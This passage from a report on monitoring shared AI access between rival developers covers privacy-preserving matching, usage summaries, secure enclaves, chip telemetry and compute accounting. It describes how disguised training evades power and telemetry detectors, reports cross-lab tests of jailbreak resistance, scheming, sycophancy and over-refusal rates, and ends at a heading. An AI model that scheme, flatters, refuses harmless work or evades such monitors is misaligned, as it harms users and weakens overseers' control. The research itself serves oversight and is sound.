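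With a modulus as small as 23, B could try every exponent. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent. A still learns how many entries B sent. B learns about the match only if A tells it or the two also run the exchange in the other direction.

Cryptographers know this method well, but no one appears to have published a test of it on AI developers' usage records. A match shows that both suppliers listed the same card, but not why the customer made the requests or whether one supplier copied its flag from the other. The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a customer who used a different card with each supplier.

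Private matching also cannot check that the lists are honest. A supplier could leave out a favoured customer, or add companies it is only curious about to learn which of them its rival suspects. A cap on the length of the lists would limit this second abuse, and an auditor could check a sample of entries against the records behind them. Even an honest exchange might raise questions under privacy law.

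### Summaries in place of logs

Once two suppliers have found a match, they may want to know what the customer was doing. A summary would give them more information than an indicator and expose less than a log. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests AI-written summaries or analyses for information a company considers too sensitive to give its auditors directly.

Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, is a well-documented example. A model first records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then converts each topic into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar lists, and uses the lists to sort the topics into clusters. Another model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, and Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings.

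Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It identified their categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Summarising 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the expense would hardly discourage a supplier from summarising a rival's safety tests.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs both the first and second models to leave out private details. It discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the finished descriptions and removes those that still contain private information about people or small organisations. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no cluster with private data remained after these steps.

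These protections make the ordinary version of Clio nearly useless for monitoring a particular recipient. A rival's safety team would appear as only one or a few accounts, so Clio would discard its cluster. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the tool's insights never analyse a specific individual's or customer's behaviour.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This version uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Investigators also used it to find accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, because Anthropic does not act on Clio's clusters alone.

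This second version could help a supplier compare a recipient's prompts with its test plan. If the plan covered refusals and deception but a large cluster consisted of ordinary coding tasks, the supplier could ask about those tasks. According to the paper, Clio can't establish intent or follow what people do with the answers, and it is poor at finding rare events. Anthropic also excludes certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which it does not keep their data, and a rival might well ask for such an agreement.

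#### Outsiders' use of the tool

In 2026 Anthropic let other organisations use Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic sampled about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each institution, using Claude.ai conversations for Stanford and Oxford and Claude Code conversations for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

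The pilot suggests that a third party could use a developer's records to answer its own questions without reading the conversations. But it fell far short of monitoring competitors. Anthropic included only consumer accounts, excluding all business and API customers. It also paid for the runs, and its staff reviewed every cluster by hand before handing over the results. An independent monitor of shared access could not leave so much to the supplier, at least if it was meant to check the supplier's accusations.

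A third-party privacy audit of the pilot reported that its testers were "unable to reidentify any users". However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's layers of protection can leak information. Using a local copy of Clio, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic commented on the feasibility of such an attack, acknowledged the general risk and described further safeguards it was exploring.

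Annamalai and colleagues fault the audit for not considering someone who can both read the published summaries and add conversations to the data. Members of a consortium could often do both, because they would receive one another's summaries and hold accounts with one another. A consortium that shared summaries should therefore treat them as sensitive, even after a model has checked them for private details.

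### What each side wants to hide

Indicators and summaries limit what a supplier reveals to others. A recipient that tests a model for safety also needs to keep secrets from the supplier, mainly its prompts (see the previous section). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing can work well only if both sides can keep their secrets.

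They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when two overlaps both contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M.

The first overlap is what the owner wants to hide and the evaluator needs, which can include the model's internals, its training data and a version without safeguards. The second is what the evaluator wants to hide and the owner needs, which bears directly on monitoring. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and guarding what it receives. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator, but watching also reveals the evaluator's test questions, which the owner has no particular need to read.

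A developer could train its model on an evaluator's questions, but even one that knows only the scoring method can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the conditions of an official emissions test and behaved differently during it. An AI developer would not need its system to detect the test, because the developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

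Testing through the owner's API does little to solve this. The owner can see everything the evaluator sends, and the evaluator has to trust that it isn't keeping the prompts. Some developers offer not to retain data, but in March 2025 Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluators got such terms or could verify them. The designers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI systems, dealt with the risk by testing models behind commercial APIs on a separate "semi-private" set and never exposing their fully private one.

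One reasonable objection to so much secrecy is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't examine. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet the evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open than those that touch on national security. Another objection is that owners can help evaluators who explain their methods. After an audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what its owner already knows.

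That second objection is weaker for rival developers, who already know how to test a large model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse the evaluation. Two developers testing each other's models are in a different bargaining position, because each has something the other wants.

They suggest three possible remedies. A trusted intermediary could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. Cryptography could perhaps prove that an API operator is not logging prompts, though they knew of no work on this. Hardware could hold the model and the questions so that neither party can read the other's material. Later tests have taken the hardware approach further.

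### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is hardware that shields a running program from everything else on the same machine, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but can't look inside it while it is running.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce signatures that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. As each layer of software loads, the chip also computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of that layer, and it signs the collected fingerprints.

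Before sending anything, both parties compare the signed fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run. A single changed line would produce a different fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the model's owner sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and then shuts down.

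Each party can also hide parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

#### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the first trial, a rehearsal in which the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and the institute supplied questions from a public biology dataset. Once everything was set up, the evaluation took under two hours. The test used only five rows of the dataset, according to Trask and colleagues, and a leak would have harmed neither party.

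In the 2026 pilot, both the model and the test questions were confidential. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and scored them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private prompts against the same model. Trask and colleagues believe the pilot was the first time the technology had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark at once. They describe the set-up in detail but do not report how the model scored.

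The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. The model depended on proprietary software that the project could not easily replace, so AVERI accepted that not all the code could be inspected or restricted to the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the system software to check its fingerprint, and Google's own service signed and verified the report of what was running.

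Trask and colleagues say an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. In this pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model under test. Two competing developers would do better to rent the enclave from a company with no stake in either. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, so an outside attempt to break the system would also be valuable.

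#### Enclaves and end use

An enclave can hide the questions and also control what comes out. If only total scores leave it, the recipient never holds the model's answers and can't train on them, so the supplier wouldn't have to monitor their later use. The design in *Double Blind Evals* allows this, but in the pilot AVERI received the answers so that its staff could score them. A rival that received answers this way could copy them. Researchers usually need to read the transcript to understand a strange result, so a scores-only rule would suit routine benchmarks better than investigations.

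If the answers must leave the enclave, the two sides could run a misuse detector inside it. The detector would scan every prompt and report to the supplier only whether the pattern fitted the agreed test. No one appears to have tried this with a rival's safety tests. One weakness is that the recipient would have to approve the detector's code and would then know what it looked for. Hiding part of the code would help the supplier but require more trust from the recipient.

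Enclaves could also let testers verify which model they are using. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and its instructions. A customer can check the running system against that policy. Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to have similar assurance, since a model's owner could otherwise submit a well-behaved version for testing and sell a different one.

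The pilot ran a small model on a machine with one graphics processor, but the largest models need many machines working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trustworthy output from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a system that uses large numbers of chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of machines.

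For now, they say, negotiating legal agreements and having both sides review the code cause more delay than hardware does. These delays are manageable for a fixed benchmark, which a company can approve once and run many times. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, an automated tester questioned the model over dozens of turns. To repeat that in an enclave, OpenAI would have had to approve Anthropic's tester as a whole, without knowing what questions it would generate.

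## What suppliers of shared computing power can observe

A supplier that lends computing power instead of a model does not see prompts or answers unless the recipient shares them, because the recipient runs its own software on the borrowed chips. But the supplier owns the machines, the power supply and the account system, and each of these provides some evidence of what the recipient is doing.

Lennart Heim and colleagues reviewed these traces in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help governments regulate AI. They rated record keeping as highly feasible, since providers already do it. They also thought providers could probably verify customers' identities, measure how much computation each customer uses, and recognise large training and inference jobs (inference means running a finished model). Providers would have to look inside a job to check its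 particular code or data.

| Signal | What the supplier can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Who ordered the chips and who paid | Who is actually using the account |
| Chip-hours | How many chips the recipient had, and for how long | How much useful work they did |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, and where | What the data was |
| Power, temperature and memory use | Whether the work looks like training | What the model was for |

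With the recipient's consent, the supplier could also read the code, the training data and the job logs, or examine the finished model. Without consent, encryption may block the supplier's access. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing, which runs programs inside secure enclaves. If the recipient uses both, the supplier can observe little beyond the signals in the table.

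### Telling training from other work

A recipient might borrow chips to run safety tests and then use the chips to train a commercial model. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. In both, the model processes the text and makes predictions. In training, the chips must also calculate how to change the model's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions, and then update the weights.

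In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. If that rate held for every 30-second stretch, a chip running only inference would raise about 88 false flags a day, so a monitor would have to wait for a sustained pattern before accusing anyone.

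Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. The hardest disguises came from an evader who had studied how an earlier version worked. The improved classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training the first time it was tested on one of these disguises. It did much better on disguised jobs that ran across several chips, detecting at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because large models need many chips.

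All of this depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter the host's monitoring system, so a supplier can largely trust its own readings. A third party that monitors for several suppliers has less reason to trust the readings it receives, because whoever owns the machines could forge them first. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that software monitoring in general may be easier to subvert than other methods.

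An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, when the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory and the current becomes less noisy.

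Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the training update specifically raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The experiment covered a single chip, and a monitor would need physical access to install the probe.

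#### Checking work against a declaration

Shared safety access comes with a stated purpose, so a monitor could learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything else for questioning. It then might not need to recognise every forbidden activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work, which was inference and idling.

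The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive readings looked unfamiliar. During a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 2,000 chips would produce about 230 false alarms an hour. Since the chips in a cluster usually work on the same job, a monitor could perhaps require unfamiliar readings from many of them before raising an alarm.

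The recordings also have to be complete and contain only the work they are supposed to show. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, a mistake any verifier would notice. Training that slipped into the recordings was more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, and so appear to be working. Safety teams would be harder to monitor this way, because their experiments may change every week and each new type of work would need a new recording.

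A meter on the whole building would be simpler to install. Many chips training one model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector designed to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. The strongest disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

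However, the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. The detector is designed to find one dominant job in a building, so monitoring a recipient that rents a few racks in a large data centre would require a meter closer to its machines.

### What a total can and can't show

Even without a classifier, a supplier can work out roughly how much computation it has lent. As an illustration, suppose it lends 2,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the recipient gets 40% of that in practice. The total is

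2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A total of 2 × 10²⁴ operations is roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing used in AI, estimates went into training GPT-4. It is a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The supplier knows the number of chips and days, but the 40% utilization is an assumption. If the recipient used every chip fully, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Simpler number formats could raise it further, since some chips do twice as many operations a second with them. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power readings don't narrow the range much. The energy used per operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same power draw can come from fewer operations that each use more energy or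 more operations that each use less.

Even a rough ceiling shows that the recipient could not have used these chips alone to train a model from scratch with as much computation as GPT-4. It could still have trained a fairly large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, so 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 5 trillion tokens.

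The same amount of computation could also have been used entirely for inference. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a finished model of that size could have processed about 15 trillion tokens. The total would be the same whether those tokens came from safety tests or from paying customers.

A classifier that separates training from inference doesn't establish whether borrowed chips are being used for safety research either. Safety researchers also train models, for example to plant a flaw in one and see whether their tests can find it. A company that diverts its borrowed chips to serve customers might run only inference.

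Small diversions are especially hard to find this way. If the roughly 26,000 answers from Anthropic's 2025 misuse tests were each 1,000 tokens long, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 10¹⁹ operations. At the same 40%, that is less than eight chip-hours, compared with 1.44 million for the whole loan in the example. A recipient could distil the answers on borrowed chips without visibly changing the total.

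A competitor with its own data centres can also benefit commercially without breaking the agreement. If it would have run the safety tests anyway, borrowing chips for them frees its own chips for commercial training. Monitoring would correctly show that the borrowed chips were used for safety work. A supplier concerned about this would have to examine the recipient's budgets to see whether it was doing more safety work than before.

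### Know-your-customer checks and workload monitoring

Most proposals for monitoring cloud computing aim to help governments, but suppliers could adapt them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim recommend that the US government set up know-your-customer checks for companies that rent out AI computing power. These checks, which Microsoft had already proposed, would help identify who is developing the most advanced models.

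Renting out chips gives a supplier more control than selling them. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls can restrict where chips first go but do not directly control resale. A cloud provider keeps the chips and can close an account if it learns the customer has lied.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to go beyond identity checks and report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reports would have included names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Lu objects that the draft did not explain how to judge what a model could do, and that providers might have had to look into customers' data to find out. The rule would have implemented parts of two executive orders, one of which President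 Trump revoked in January 2025.

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes a fuller system, in which a customer declares its work and the provider compares the declaration with what it observes. If they didn't match, the provider could ask for an explanation, as a bank might about a suspicious payment. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, while riskier work might need continuous monitoring. Heim and colleagues also want providers to standardise and combine their reports, because a customer could otherwise split a large job among several of them. Suppliers of shared safety access would need to do the same to know how much computing power a recipient had borrowed in total.

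#### Privacy and practicality

Lu's main objection is constitutional. She argues that if the US government made providers open customers' encrypted data, this could be an unreasonable search, and that forcing them to write decryption tools could be compelled speech. She sees less of a problem with reporting objective measures, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run, and most of the signals in the table above would be measures of this kind. Her argument concerns government orders, so a supplier and a recipient could still agree to closer monitoring in a contract, though the recipient would want the terms to be specific.

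In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) doubt that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with better privacy technology. They also wonder whether misuse would involve enough computation to stand out. They propose combining weak signals. For example, a jump in computing use together with a warning from a content classifier might justify inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fitted a verified user's known purpose. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs one of the clouds in question.

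Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks are harder for inference than for training, because a large training run usually has one identifiable customer, while inference can involve large numbers of small automated requests. This difficulty matters less for shared safety access, where a supplier deals with a few organisations that have signed agreements. Ansari also points out that cloud monitoring can't cover models whose weights anyone can download and run elsewhere.

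### When the host is also a rival

Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also build models that compete with theirs. Even signals that contain no customer data could be commercially useful to them. The number of chips in a training run gives an idea of the size of a rival's next model. If the run ends and inference rises sharply, a release may be close.

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the readings do not expose code, data or model weights. This protects content reasonably well but does little to hide a company's plans. Faster sensors could also reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. A rival host could therefore steal a model's design using the same probe that helps a neutral inspector find hidden training.

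The host can also punish a customer by slowing or limiting its work, which *Governing Through the Cloud* lists among the possible responses to a suspected violation. A host that wanted to delay a competitor's research could find a pretext to investigate. A host may also be tempted to overlook real misuse by a high-spending customer to protect its own income.

One remedy would be for a third party to own the sensors, keep the raw recordings and set the rules for alarms. In Kimpson's design, the verifier already owns and controls the probe. The third party could tell the host only that a job did not match its declaration, and give the recipient a chance to explain before anyone restricted its access. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such probes would probably need continuous on-site monitoring, which would be expensive. Because the host would still have its own meters and billing records, this arrangement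 would protect the recipient better against unfair accusations than against snooping by the host.

The host could also be an organisation that sells no models. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and the UK's AI Research Resource, for example, are public programmes that award computing time to researchers for proposed projects. A researcher's application could serve as the declaration. The programme could compare it with the chip-hours and type of work its meters recorded, and ask about any large difference before granting more time.

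## Cases in which one developer gave a rival access

In public disputes over access, AI developers have argued about contracts, and the penalty has been a closed account. The best-known disputes concern ordinary commercial access. They are still relevant to safety testing because in each one the supplier had to decide, with no outside body to do so for it, whether a competitor would use its model for an acceptable purpose.

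### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API on 29 July 2025, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The news came out on 1 August, shortly before OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.

The Decoder, relying on WIRED, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

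Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said publicly that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for writing and editing software, ahead of the GPT-5 launch. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that evaluating other companies' systems to benchmark progress and improve safety was "industry standard". She said OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision to restrict its access but found it disappointing, and added that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to the OpenAI API.

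Anthropic complained about OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code, and OpenAI defended comparison tests, so both could be telling the truth. Giving Claude Code and GPT-5 the same programming tasks to see which did better would be benchmarking, but using Claude Code to write software for GPT-5 would not. The public accounts don't establish whether OpenAI's engineers did one or both. Nulty did not accuse OpenAI of distillation in the statement as the press quoted it.

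#### What the contract covered

Anthropic's terms, as quoted in *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), barred customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", and from reverse engineering or duplicating the service. An exception for anything Anthropic had "expressly approved" follows the words about training.

Benchmarking does not appear in the quoted terms, so to find a breach, Anthropic had to treat OpenAI staff's use of Claude as part of building a competing product. That reading is reasonable if the engineers were using Claude to help write code for GPT-5, but less so if they were only measuring Claude, since companies in most industries buy and test their competitors' products. The position of the exception also makes it arguable whether Anthropic's approval would permit only training or any competing use.

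Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". OpenAI described its conduct in almost the same words, and the exception would seem to cover that conduct if the description was accurate. If it was inaccurate, Anthropic presumably had evidence of some other use, but neither Crouse nor The Decoder reports what that evidence was, how many requests were involved or how Anthropic found out.

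The scope of the exception is uncertain. Crouse writes that Anthropic said it would allow OpenAI access for these purposes, but The Decoder writes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

A better-drafted exception might not have helped much, because the reported prompts could serve both safety and product work. For example, OpenAI could use scores on questions about self-harm to check whether GPT-5 gave dangerous answers, or whether it refused so often that users might prefer Claude. Testing creative writing is much harder to justify as safety work, but Anthropic's exception also covered benchmarks, and a creative writing test is a benchmark.

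Anthropic wrote the terms, held the usage records, decided that OpenAI had broken the terms and closed the account. It also had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder notes that OpenAI reportedly wanted GPT-5 to beat its rivals at programming, where Claude Code was ahead. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. It may have had excellent evidence, and it had little reason to publish details of how it monitors its customers. But nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the decision was justified or just served Anthropic's interests, which is the usual problem when a supplier is the only one monitoring use.

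### The safety tests of the same summer

The two companies were also cooperating during this period. They tested each other's models in June and early July, before the cutoff, and published the results on 27 August, four weeks after it.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it considered representative of OpenAI's most widely used models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the results with those of its own models. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the version of the API that Anthropic's testing software best supported. OpenAI's report describes relaxing filters for such tests as common practice when developers look for dangerous capabilities.

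The main results were as follows.

| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied after a simple request; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so markedly in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Flattering the user | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
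| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without web browsing | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

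Neither company offers these figures as a precise ranking. Bowman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to score the conversations, normally without telling it which model it was judging. They warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. In its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude, word for word, prompts that people had written to exploit weaknesses in particular models, mostly OpenAI's own. Claude may have done well partly because the prompts were aimed at other models.

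#### Did anyone track the use?

In describing the terms of the exercise, neither company mentions an agreed test plan, separate accounts for the testers or any check on how the answers were later used.

OpenAI's staff were reportedly sending Claude safety-related prompts through ordinary developer access in the same period. A dedicated account for the agreed tests would have taken little effort to set up, and would at least have let Anthropic tell the approved traffic from the rest.

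The two companies' methods would also have needed different kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's replayed prompts were fixed in advance, so it could have given a monitor a digital fingerprint of each one. The monitor could then have recognised the declared tests automatically and examined only the rest. This would not have worked for Anthropic's automated tester, a version of Claude Opus 4 without refusal training, which created new situations during testing and produced thousands of conversations. A monitor could have compared the subjects of these conversations with the 250 starting prompts, but it would have had to judge how far a conversation could move from those subjects and still count as part of the test.

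#### Useful for safety and for business

The published findings had commercial value. A company that sells a chatbot has to choose between a model that often declines to answer and one that often gets things wrong. OpenAI learned how Anthropic had made that choice, and wrote that studying both companies' approaches was valuable. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools.

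This was not improper, since both companies had agreed to the exercise and published their findings, which let other developers learn from it too. But the exercise makes a rule against competitive benefit look unworkable, because a safety test that taught the tester nothing about building a better model would hardly be worth running. The clearest difference between this exercise and the use Anthropic objected to is that Anthropic had given permission for the exercise.

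A written test plan could record that permission by listing the models, accounts, dates and types of test. Researchers often discover what they want to test only after seeing the first results, so they would find it irritating to ask before each addition, and the supplier would need to answer quickly.

OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought more standard testing software would make future rounds easier. It also suggested that independent evaluators such as government institutes could help with this. Only two companies took part in 2025, and the cross-testing deal that apparently fell through in 2026 involved the same two.

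### When a customer becomes a rival

A competitor can buy a customer that a supplier has carefully vetted. This happened to OpenAI with Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. In June it announced that it would buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. It completed the purchase on 14 August.

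Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

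OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything, and wrote of its "enormous respect" for Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together. It based its decision on what other companies under the same owner had done and did not cite usage records. A supplier can legitimately consider the conduct of those companies, but the recipient then cannot protect its access by behaving well. Musk also had a personal feud with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and later sued, losing the case in May.

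The contract may have hurried the decision. OpenAI had only a limited period after a change of control in which to cancel. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved as the new owner, it might have lost that right. As a compromise, OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and withheld future models in the meantime. A clause that let a supplier demand an inspection after a takeover, and cancel later if the inspection went badly, would have given it a less drastic option.

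Such a clause would also not have covered Cursor's work helping a competitor of OpenAI build a model well before the purchase closed. Fortune (2026) quoted a June statement from SpaceX that its AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months". A supplier that wants to know about such partnerships needs customers to declare them as well as changes of ownership.

Anthropic had faced a similar question a year earlier and acted sooner. In June 2025 it cut off most of the Claude access it gave Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The purchase Anthropic had guarded against never happened. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and another company, Cognition, took over the business.

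#### The shutoff that didn't happen

OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November, the day it was due to end, without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI had said in August that it felt a new responsibility to ensure Astra was used properly.

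OpenAI said the agreement came with stronger protections governing the use of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by both companies had made it possible. It also said it had improved its own safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI has not described the protections, which could include something close to monitoring of end use by the two companies, or could be little more than stricter contract language and some filters. Clubic notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind either.

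Clubic repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before listing its shares, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. TechCrunch also speculated that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If such business reasons played a part, they show how hard it is for a supplier to carry out a threat against a lucrative customer.

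The same pressure would be weaker in a safety exchange, where little or no money changes hands. But a supplier would also lose little by cutting off a tester it found troublesome, so the tester might need more protection than a paying customer does.

Even if OpenAI had gone through with the shutoff, programmers could have kept using its models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices. OpenAI would then have had many separate customers connecting through one competitor's software. It might have logged every request and still not known what data the competitor handled along the way. In a safety exchange, the supplier should therefore ask who holds a tester's account, what software the tester uses, and who operates that software.

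### One evaluator, four rival developers

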